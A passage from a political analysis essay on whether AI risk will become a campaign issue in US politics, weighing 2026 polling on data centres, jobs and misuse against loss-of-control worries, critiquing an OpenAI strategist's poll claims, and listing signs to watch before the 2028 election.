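Both parties could instead keep campaigning on data centres and jobs and say little about catastrophe. By early October, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres, according to *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026). In November, voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. Goldman Sachs has warned investors that temporary moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, so the argument over data centres will continue for some time.

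Worries about jobs could last even longer. In March, an earlier edition of the same poll, Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park found that young adults in particular were growing warier of AI and concerned about employment.

Voters who worry about AI safety don't necessarily worry most about loss of control. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. Misuse is part of AI risk, but a candidate can respond to it by promising to catch hackers and terrorists.

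Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Hendrix that people were describing 2026 as the affordability election, but she thought the deeper theme was that people felt powerless. On the same panel, Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society wondered whether voters would be satisfied with lower utility bills or wanted broader limits on the power of the rich. A politician could address all of these concerns without mentioning catastrophic AI risk.

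The easiest course for a party is to leave its position unchanged. A policy that does little about frontier AI can still win votes, and politicians may keep it until an incident makes it look inadequate.

### Will 2028 be an election about AI?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote the day after the midterms that AI would be "the number-one issue" of the 2028 presidential election. In 2026 about 3 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the country's most important issue. AI would need to reach about 20 percent to rival the economy, which could happen if many people lose their jobs to it. But many of those people would probably name jobs as their main concern.

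Lehane cites polling in which voters preferred, by 25 points, a candidate who leads their party on AI policy to one who follows it. This is weak evidence that campaigning on AI risk would help a candidate, because most people prefer leaders to followers on any subject. He also reports that 66 percent supported continued AI development, including 53 percent who wanted stronger safeguards, while 24 percent favoured a pause.

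OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The two polls are compatible, because a person who wants a slowdown could reasonably tell Lehane's pollster that development should continue with stronger safeguards. But a candidate who read only Lehane's poll would underestimate how many voters want AI companies to move more slowly.

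He also advises candidates to find a "third path" between AI without speed limits and control by "a self-appointed elite", one that treats AI as a tool people should learn to use. OpenAI, his employer, sells that tool, and he helped advise on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future. His first question for candidates, though, is how they will keep AI safe and people in control. Candidates will probably need an answer if even OpenAI's political strategist expects them to need one.

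### Signs to watch, from January 2027 to November 2028

Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the current session ends in January 2027. Sponsors of the superintelligence ban, the FRONTIER Act and Hawley's testing programme will then have to reintroduce them. The number of Democratic leaders and committee chairs who sign on will be an early sign of which camp is winning.

Primary debates will probably begin in the summer of 2027. Democrats held the first debate of the 2020 campaign in June 2019, and Republicans held their first for 2024 in August 2023.

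| When | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | A committee votes on mandatory tests for frontier models | Democrats have chosen a specific goal |
| By June 2027 | Congress passes a frontier bill, and Trump signs or vetoes it | A signature would reduce party competition; a veto would sharpen it |
| June to December 2027 | Candidates raise loss of control in debates before a moderator asks | They think primary voters care about it |
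| January to June 2028 | Candidates pay for ads about AI risk that don't mention data centres | They think the issue can win votes by itself |
| Summer 2028 | The party platforms commit to rules for frontier models | The parties expect to defend those rules in a general election |
| September to November 2028 | A party leads on AI by more than it leads on other issues | Voters have begun to trust that party on AI in particular |

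The 2028 Republican platform may be more informative than the Democratic one, because Democrats are likely to include some promise about AI safety whether or not they mean to campaign on it. If Republicans promise to test frontier models, the party will have moved away from Trump's position, and Democrats will have a rival on the issue.
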